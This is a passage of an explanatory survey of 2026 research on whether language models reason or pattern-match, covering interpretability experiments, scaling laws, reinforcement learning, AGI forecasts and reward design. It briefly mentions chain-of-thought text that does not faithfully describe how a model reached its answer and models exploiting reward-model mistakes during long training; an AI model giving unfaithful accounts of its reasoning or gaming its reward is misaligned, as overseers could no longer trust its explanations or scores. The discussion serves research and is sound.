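*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) questions the assumption that people do something more principled than pattern matching. The researchers gave short everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 models. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, because the soup isn't on the stove, but both people and models usually got it wrong.

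People averaged 71%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Many other models also had trouble with the scenarios that people found hard, and details that shouldn't matter affected both people and these models. When the soup was changed to coffee, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was changed to stew. People and models were also more accurate about whether a city was still north of Ali after he turned around than about whether a painting was.

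Carelessness doesn't explain all of these mistakes. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong often repeated the mistake when they saw the question again, and some defended their answer. But a few of the mistakes may be reasonable readings. A storyteller who mentions a stove usually has a reason, so a reader might assume that the stove heats the stew.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models, particularly Gemma-4-12b, whose answers were most like people's. They studied attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the one the network is processing. The experiment had three steps:

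1. They changed each prompt in two ways. Replacing "north" with "south" should change the answer, while replacing "painting" with "mountain" should not.
2. They ran the original prompt again, but swapped in one head's activity from a changed prompt. If activity from the "south" version altered the model's preference between answers, the head was sensitive to the abstract relation. If activity from the "mountain" version did, it was sensitive to content.
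3. They switched off the most sensitive heads of each type and measured how far the model's answers still resembled people's.

On average across 15 models, switching off the content-sensitive attention heads quickly made the model less humanlike, while switching off the abstract ones had less effect than switching off heads at random.

This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of scores because it changes the suspected cause and observes the effect. It explains why models resemble people, including in their mistakes, and suggests that pattern matching is a large part of ordinary human thought. It doesn't reveal the mechanism in people, since nobody can switch off parts of a human brain in the same way. It also doesn't explain the most accurate models, which resembled people less because they avoided common human errors. The researchers couldn't inspect those models' internals.

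The results also weaken the contrast critics rely on. If sensitivity to irrelevant details proves that a system isn't reasoning, people often aren't reasoning either. We could accept that conclusion, but then "pattern matching" would be a poor reason to place models below human level.

### Zenil's test

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues published a test in Nature Communications that was meant not to depend on human ideas of intelligence. It measures abstraction and prediction, which Zenil connects through compression in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 has a short description, "keep doubling", that also predicts the next number. A random sequence has no description much shorter than itself. Zenil compares compression to science, in which a few laws replace long tables of the planets' positions.

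Some newer models scored worse than their predecessors. Zenil concludes that developers have tuned models to human-centred tests without improving these deeper abilities. But he measures models against an ideal system that makes no mistakes, which he says no person could match, so a low score isn't evidence that a model is below human level.

He doesn't fully agree with the critics either. He told Nautilus that the view that pattern matching and more data are enough is "more right than I believed", and that models can do some very basic abstract reasoning. He credits the recent mathematical proofs partly to the symbolic software that developers connect to models. Such software can calculate exactly and reject bad steps, but a person or another system still has to come up with the good ones.

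### Is the chain of thought the real process?

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) defines reasoning as requiring intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. Reasoning models write such steps, but the written steps may help produce the answer without being a complete or accurate account of how the model reached it.

There is good evidence that the reasoning text helps. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software preserved its earlier reasoning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on tasks that reward step-by-step work, reasoning models recover from visible failures two to three times as often as ordinary models. But on LogiQA2, a logic test that the paper classes as pattern matching, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher.

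The evidence that the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer is weaker. Marcus cites work by Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who found that chains of thought don't always match what models do, and that a correct-looking chain can end in a wrong answer. In Dziri's multiplication experiment, described earlier, older models did the reverse and reached right answers after wrong steps. In both cases, something other than the written steps must have influenced the result.

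In Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, replacing a painting with a mountain changes the activity of particular attention heads and so can change the answer, but a model is unlikely to list "it was a painting" among its reasons. They also found heads that respond to relations such as "north of", mostly at later stages of processing than the heads that respond to content. Other studies they cite found structured representations of colour, space and the state of a game inside models. These findings count against Floridi and colleagues' view that language models work without any model of the world. They also mean that a model can use intermediate information it never writes down, so its chain of thought is at best a partial record.

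People have this problem too, as the participants who defended their wrong answers show. We don't usually conclude that they can't reason, but we become more careful about assuming that their explanations are what led to their answers. We need the same care when a model explains a moral choice, because its stated reasons may not match the choices it makes.

### Does the process matter if the answers are right?

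Whether a model reasons or matches patterns matters very little for a mathematical proof. The Riemann proof is valid if its steps follow, whether Claude found them by insight, by search or by adapting old techniques. Anyone who insists that Claude wasn't reasoning has to name something that reasoning can do and Claude's method can't. Marcus wrote in 2025 that his argument about unfamiliar problems had force against reasoning models, but the proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strict version of it. Either models can now go well beyond their training data, or that data covers far more new mathematics than he supposed.

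How a model reaches its answers matters more when someone uses its past answers to predict how it will do on new problems. Marcus warns that when a model solves the Tower of Hanoi with four discs, its user may wrongly conclude that it has a general solution. Similarly, a model that recalls the answers to famous riddles will do well on those riddles but not on altered versions of them.

Whether it matters if a model reasons or matches patterns depends on how the model is used. When each answer can be reliably checked, the process doesn't matter to the user, though it still interests scientists. Without such a check, knowing how the model reaches its answers is one of the few ways to judge whether it will cope with a new case. In ethics, people also judge the process itself. A model that advises someone to keep a promise only because similar stories usually end that way may give acceptable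 advice, but it lacks moral competence.

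## Will more computing power carry reasoning to human level?

When a model fails at something, its developer usually tries to fix the problem by putting more computing power into the next model. Developers can use that power for pretraining, for reinforcement learning, or for each answer the finished model gives.

More pretraining means a larger network, more text, or both. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a problem many times, an automatic check marks the final answers, and training makes the text that led to right answers more probable. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek rewarded R1, an early reasoning model, only for correct answers, not for good intermediate steps, yet R1 learned to write long chains of thought. More computing power during inference, when the model answers a question, allows a longer chain of thought or more attempts. A developer pays for training once but for inference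 every time someone asks a question.

### What ten times the computing power buys

Researchers measure pretraining by showing the model text it has never seen and recording the probability it gives to each token that comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 40%.

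Across a wide range of training runs, loss has followed a power law:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

*C* is the computing power used in training. *E* is the loss that no model can go below, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate *E*, *A* and α from smaller runs and use them to predict the loss of a bigger one.

Suppose α is 0.15, which is close to what a 2022 DeepMind study implies for text. Ten times the computing power then multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71. If a model has a loss of 0.91 and the floor is 0.5, the loss drops to 0.79. If the floor is 0.7, it drops only to 0.85. In both cases, each halving of the distance to the floor takes about 100 times the computing power. The formula assumes that the developer's methods stay the same, but better methods can reach the same loss with less computing power.

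### Why nobody can read abilities off the loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of the company's models on its internal code. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of a chain of thought. A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects new abilities at around 0.68–0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and he stresses that nobody could have predicted the abilities that appeared at the earlier levels.

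One reason is that loss is an average over every token, and most tokens, such as brackets, common words and the ends of familiar phrases, can be predicted without reasoning. A model that learns to get the hard step of a proof right improves on only a handful of tokens in thousands, so its average loss barely changes.

Test scores also depend on how a model spreads probability across the wrong answers, which loss doesn't measure. Suppose a model gives the right option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 40%. It will pick that option if the three wrong ones have 20% each, but not if one of them has 45%. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

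Pretraining loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) made this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI. He considers loss a good forecast of a model's strength after pretraining, but reinforcement learning can make the model much stronger without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

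| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but it scored well below both reasoning models.

### The case for continued progress

OpenAI's curve up to the end of 2025 can support either side. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, released nearly three years after GPT-4, predicted the test text only slightly better. People who said pretraining had stalled were roughly right about OpenAI, but the models kept improving because of reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning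 models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

Then pretraining sped up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures as rare evidence from inside a closed company.

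These data cover less than a year and come from one developer, OpenAI, which admits that its test set is small. The company also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Longer tokens are each harder to predict, so without a correction the graph would understate the improvement in those years. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but thezvi doubts this. Even if the size of the jump is wrong, the mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to believe that nothing changed.

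The optimists' best argument is that progress has several sources and doesn't depend on all of them at once. Todd (2026) lists four in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking, and the software that lets a model work as an agent. In March 2025 he predicted that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have, but his numerical forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low. He also scored other people's forecasts over the same 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

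Todd is grading a debate in which he took a side, and 18 months is a short test. Still, the wrong predictions mostly underestimated what AI could do. Researchers had used the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as an example of what scaling could not do, and models now solve nearly all of them. Five weeks before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Tao thought that it needed something beyond current AI. In early 2025, Epoch AI published a guess that an AI had about a 3 in 5 chance of beating top mathematicians, by the end of 2027, at proving or disproving arbitrary statements within 30 days. The author called this a bold claim. It looks much less bold now, though nobody has run that contest.

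Language models have done things that people predicted they couldn't, so the failure of every current model at a task is weak evidence that the next one will fail too. But this record doesn't show that models will overcome every limit. People remember the predictions that failed spectacularly, and abilities that models still lack, such as running a household for a year, rarely make news.

### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

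Reinforcement learning produced much of the improvement in models' reasoning between 2024 and 2026. It may teach a model to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may only make the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. If it does only the second, pretraining limits which problems the model can solve, and more reinforcement learning will eventually stop helping.

Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in April 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. They compared models before and after this training using a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

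1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This can happen if, for example, a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on a single attempt before training, and after training has a 60% chance on four fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Invented model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
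| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 2% | 99% |
| After training | 48% | 80% |

The training has made this model far more useful but has narrowed what it can do. Yue and colleagues concluded that something similar happens in real models. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, could add new abilities.

One good reply came from Wen and colleagues, who objected in June 2025 that pass@*k* gives credit for lucky answers. In AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use for these tests, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. When Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead at large *k*. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, so their result depends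 on how accurate that model was.

A team at Nvidia gave the other reply in *ProRL* (May 2025). They trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Together, these results suggest that short reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, while longer training can add new ones. The experiments used small or medium-sized open models from 2025, and nobody outside the companies can repeat them on the models used for the 2026 proofs.

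The distinction also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. The model can do each step, but its chance of getting all 20 right is about one in a million, so in practice it cannot write the proof. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the chance of completing the proof rises to 36%.

### Ord on the price of scaling

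Reinforcement learning may work but require too much computing power to be practical. Ord argued this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), using charts that OpenAI had published for o1 and o3.

In the charts for o1, accuracy on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% when OpenAI let the model use 100 times as much computing power on each answer. It rose only from about 33% to 66% when OpenAI instead used 100 times as much on reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in inference therefore added about 30 points, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about half that. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the computing power. The later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

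Developers could accept such poor returns because they started with very little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the combined total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Total training cost multiplies by |
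| --- | --- |
| From 1% to 10% | 1.1 |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 |

Ord estimated that each row of the table represents about the same improvement. He thought that xAI had reached the point of using as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training with Grok 4 in July 2025, and that the other leading companies were not far behind. He expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability. A jump as large as those between the early GPT models would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, which would use five years' worth of the world's electricity.

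That leaves inference, but if a model needs 30 times as many tokens to give a better answer, each of those answers costs about 30 times as much. Ord also thinks inference mainly gives a model more time to solve a problem and does not make it more intelligent.

Ord's arithmetic holds if a developer's methods stay the same, but methods have changed. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra beat the o3 preview's score at less than a thousandth of the cost. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Ord puts pretraining in the o3 period at about 10^25. Better methods seem to have mattered more than a vastly larger computer in producing a model that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

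Ord also wrote that pretraining had stalled, and OpenAI's figures suggest he was right at the time, but pretraining was making progress again months later. His estimate of how much computing power reinforcement learning needs is still useful. However, his fear that developers might be losing the ability to turn computing power into intelligence did not come true in 2026.

### Running out of text

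Pretraining also needs text, and the supply is limited. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public text written by people, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Without new text, a larger network gains less from each extra unit of computing power.

Models can write some of the missing text. Epoch AI explains that when a reasoning model reaches an answer that a program can confirm, its chain of thought becomes a worked example for training other models. This helps most in mathematics and programming. Nobody can check a million pieces of marriage advice this way, and training on unchecked advice would pass on its mistakes.

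### LeCun, Marcus and the missing parts

Other critics doubt that any amount of computing power would be enough, because they think the design is wrong. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that text provides too little information. He calculates that by age four, a child has taken in at least as much data through her eyes as the largest models get from text, and she learns from what she sees that unsupported cups fall. He wants systems that learn an internal model of the world, largely from video, and plan by predicting the effects of their actions.

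He has also argued that writing one token at a time makes errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000.

The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and permanent, which is wrong for current models. They often notice mistakes and go back, and a proof checker or a failed program reveals others. If the assumption held, no model could have helped write 17 million lines of valid Lean code. LeCun's argument about the physical world has held up better. In Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of easy questions, most wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and longer reasoning did little to fix them.

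Marcus has said for years that scaling makes neural networks better on average without making them dependable, and he wants developers to combine them with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules exactly. The power law shows why he might be right. If a model's error rate fell only as fast as the loss in the earlier example, cutting errors to a tenth would take nearly five million times the computing power. In practice, reliability has improved much faster than that, with METR's 80% time horizon doubling about every four months. But Marcus' recommendation has held up better than his predictions, since part of the improvement comes from giving models code to run and programs that check their work, which is close to what he proposed.

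Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* reports a similar view from Peiyang Song, a co-author of the survey of reasoning failures described earlier. Song thinks that language models are clearly part of the route to AGI but that scaling alone is unlikely to fix every failure. He says new architectures and stronger world models may also be needed. Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute goes further and says researchers have basically found the limits of the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. He said this in early 2026, and transformers have since done things that few people would have expected of them then.

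People learn from far less data than language models do. A child hears about 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas Meta trained Llama 3, a model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, since the child also sees, touches and asks questions, and has a brain shaped by evolution. But it suggests that much more efficient learning is possible.

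People also keep learning. A new employee who makes a mistake on Monday can remember it on Friday. A language model's network normally stays fixed after training, so what it works out in one conversation is lost in the next unless software saves it as notes. Critics call the missing ability continual learning, and some think no model can replace an experienced worker without it.

Models can learn a lot within a single task. When software preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra usually worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules aren't explained, in fewer actions than the human baseline. This is strong evidence that models can learn from a little experience, but weaker evidence about learning over months, because each game ends after a few hundred moves. Saved notes may turn out to be enough for longer learning, as they are for a doctor who reads a patient's file before each visit, but doctors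 also build up judgement that they never write down.

Evidence from ordinary work is less encouraging than the benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. The length of research task that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Naam thinks that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to mark them. He doesn't deny that the models are impressive, but he claims that forecasters have been extrapolating the wrong trend.

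### Forecasts of human-level AI

The best-known forecasts differ by more than 20 years. Lee (2026) compares three of them in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* and finds that one, the "AGI 2027" prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026*, has no definition, so nobody will be able to say whether it came true.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026, defining AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% expert in 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival year of 2050.

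The forecasting site Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI, which must pass a Turing test and a school mathematics exam, solve a set of language puzzles, and learn an old video game. Another question, about the first "general" AI, requires the system to pass a harder Turing test and assemble a model car.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts milestones in AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It defines Top-Expert-Dominating AI as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

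| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Date or probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First "general" AI | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI across non-physical work | 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

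The two Metaculus dates show how much a forecast can depend on the definition used. Both are from the same month, but they are four years apart, and only one of the definitions requires a robot. Similarly, a Superhuman AI Researcher might be unable to run a law firm, so that milestone could arrive well before AGI as the institute defines it.

Different definitions only partly explain the gap between these forecasts. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding as the institute's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues think it could well arrive more than 20 years earlier. They expect faster progress than the institute does because they think AI will accelerate AI research, so that each advance brings the next one closer.

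Their forecasts also change quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) predicted when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the trend was faster and partly because he had cut the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

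The November update rests mainly on a METR report about Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Even in their most aggressive model, Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of a speed-up this large below 4%. They call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary. Several simple extrapolations also point to late 2027 or mid-2028, but some rely on employees' or companies' own estimates of how much AI helps them. Naam's data come from other companies, so both sides may be describing their evidence correctly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

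All of these forecasts came before the Riemann proof of 20 November. *Гипотеза Римана* reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has since raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Legg has usually used "AGI" to mean a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, a much lower bar than outperforming the best experts. The proof is a good reason to expect automated researchers sooner in fields where a computer can check the result. It should shift the institute's 2050 date less, because much non-physical work involves things like teaching, managing and advising people.

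## Why would some kinds of reasoning improve more slowly?

The most popular explanation is that models improve fastest where a computer can check their answers. A program can test code or verify a proof in seconds, so developers can have a model attempt millions of problems and reward each success. Nobody has a program that can check whether a model gave a grieving widow good advice. If this explanation is right, moral, emotional and practical reasoning should improve more slowly than mathematical reasoning, because developers can't give models nearly as much graded practice in those areas.

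According to the AI policy researcher Helen Toner in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, how far these other kinds of reasoning fall behind depends on two questions: which other hard problems developers can find a way to grade automatically, and how much practice on graded problems helps with everything else. Developers need a good answer to at least one of these questions if rapid progress is to continue beyond mathematics and programming. They can hire people to grade answers instead, but then the amount of practice depends on how many graders they can pay and how fast they work. Difficult medical answers also need graders with medical training.

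Toner points out that a question can have a definite answer that is still hard to check. A proposed way to make a chemical either works or doesn't, but finding out takes a laboratory experiment. A poem that has to meet a list of constraints has no single right version, but checking whether a given poem meets them is fairly easy. The earlier question of whether to leave a secure job to care for a parent has no agreed right answer, and a choice is hard to check because the person who makes it never finds out how the other one would have gone.

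### One step of training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check determines the reward. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two reach the right answer, those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the average reward is 0.25.

A widely used algorithm called GRPO then compares each attempt with the average. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give the formula for the "advantage" of attempt *i*:

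*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, and the standard deviation of the eight rewards is 0.433. Each right attempt gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. With Liu and colleagues' settings, raising a token's probability more than 30% or lowering it more than 20% in one round doesn't improve the training objective any further, which keeps a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much.

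The algorithm doesn't identify which parts of an attempt were good, so a pointless detour in a correct attempt gets the same +1.73 as the key insight. These errors mostly average out over many thousands of attempts, because useful steps appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones.

To learn from a problem, the model also needs a mix of successes and failures. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model with a 5% success rate will fail all eight about 66% of the time. Grading mistakes also make the model more likely to repeat errors. If two of the eight attempts are right but the checker also passes a wrong one, the wrong one gets the same positive advantage as the right ones.

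### Choosing among many attempts

A checker is as useful after training as during it. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time, the chance that 50 independent attempts include at least one right answer is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A user with a checker can find that answer, while a user who picks one of the 50 at random is still right only 5% of the time.

When a model answers the same question many times, taking the most common answer can help if the answers are numbers. This doesn't work for advice, because 50 letters to a worried parent will all be different, so there is no most common one to take.

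Developers can also train a model to choose the best of several attempts. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, a 2026 paper, reports that this training helped more in mathematics than in programming. One reason it gives is that software tests are less thorough than mathematical checks, so a program with a bug may pass and a good one may fail because of its formatting. Another is that programs are harder to compare, so weaker tests may not explain the whole difference.

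There are signs of the same effect within mathematics. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) observes that most tests ask for a number or a multiple-choice answer because these are convenient to grade. Strong models, including o3, struggled to derive more complicated expressions. Training with language models as graders raised scores on these problems and on the ordinary formats.

### Does practice at mathematics help elsewhere?

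Practice carries over well between similar tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model from Moonshot AI, on 1,700 coding tasks. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The largest rise came on jobs that take several hours, which the training didn't include. However, that result is based on only 20 jobs, of which the model finished one before the training and five after it.

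Researchers disagree about whether training a model on mathematics helps it with other subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that it does if the model learns by reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, on mathematics problems alone. They rewarded one copy when its own attempts reached the right answer, and trained the other to imitate a larger model's worked solutions.

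| Average score on four tests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tests that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The last group includes following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. (The 51.0 is the average of the four scores that Huan and colleagues list. Their table has 60.0, apparently by mistake.) Much of the rise in the middle row comes from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The imitating copy did equally well, so the untrained model may have scored badly partly because it didn't know the expected answer format. Without that test, reinforcement learning still added nine or ten points.

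Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared the scores of 18 open models on 16 tests before and after reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points in the fields covered by that training and fell by 3.19 points in other fields. Models trained on mathematics, programming or both improved in both subjects but fell by 0.27 points on a group of tests covering medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Results outside the training fields varied widely, with one model losing 28 points and another gaining 24.

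Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 elsewhere. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy subjects got better at mathematics but worse at those subjects, although its training also used verifiable rewards. This is some evidence against the verifiability hypothesis, which says that reasoning improves more slowly where answers are harder to check. Medical exams have answer keys, as mathematics exams do, but they also test knowledge of things like the effects of drugs, which a small model won't learn from algebra problems.

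In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found that open models that had learned to reason on mathematics did worse than ordinary chat models on everyday requests, such as outlining an essay or planning meals. Many of these models had learned partly by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the kind of training that damaged Huan and colleagues' model, but a large gap remained even after further reinforcement learning.

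### Separating the problems from the reward

These studies differ in their starting models, training problems, rewards and tests, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Where and What to Reward?* In their main comparison, every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used 5,000 prompts, but they varied the kind of prompt and the kind of reward separately. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between answers to predict which they would prefer.

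| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many fields | Answer check | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Questions from many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on chat with no answer key improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics with a checker. The mathematics training scored slightly higher only on the hardest problems, with 14.3% against 11.7% on the AIME competition. Chat scores depended much more on the type of training. Mathematics training raised them a long way from a very low base, but to less than half the level that chat training reached. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

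Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the starting models and in what the studies measured. A model fresh from pretraining can improve with almost any practice, and the first 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the improvement in mathematics. Huan and colleagues measured gains of this kind. Hu and colleagues started from models that had received some further training and so had less room to improve, and many of their tests required specialist knowledge. Bhaskar and colleagues measured the quality of whole replies, which isn't rewarded when training checks only the final answer.

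Yin and colleagues' results also weaken the verifiability hypothesis. Without a checker, small models can get better at mathematics and improve quickly at conversation. But each training run took only about three hours. The leading developers train for far longer, which gives a model many more chances to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Training without a checker

Developers can often use a language model to grade work, even work it couldn't do well itself. Toner compares this to how she can recognise a good logo, although she calls herself a terrible designer. If judging writing is easier than producing it, a model that writes only moderately well can help train a better one.

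Models also seem to handle open-ended requests better when they reason before replying. Bhaskar and colleagues trained models to write a chain of thought before each reply, and a reward model scored only the reply. Across 40 training runs on models with seven or eight billion parameters, they typically scored 3 to 7 points higher on chat tests than models trained the same way without a chain of thought.

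Rubrics split one large judgement into several small ones. Suppose someone writes to a medical chatbot about chest pain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use four kinds of criterion, and a rubric for this message might include one of each:

- tell the person to get emergency help (essential, weight 1.0)
- avoid recommending anything dangerous (pitfall, 0.9)
- ask when the pain started (important, 0.7)
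- use a kind tone (optional, 0.3)

A language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If *c*ⱼ is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and *w*ⱼ is its weight, the reward is

*r* = Σ*w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ*w*ⱼ

An answer that meets every criterion except asking when the pain started gets 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. If the rubric's only criterion is matching the answer key, the formula gives the same reward as RLVR.

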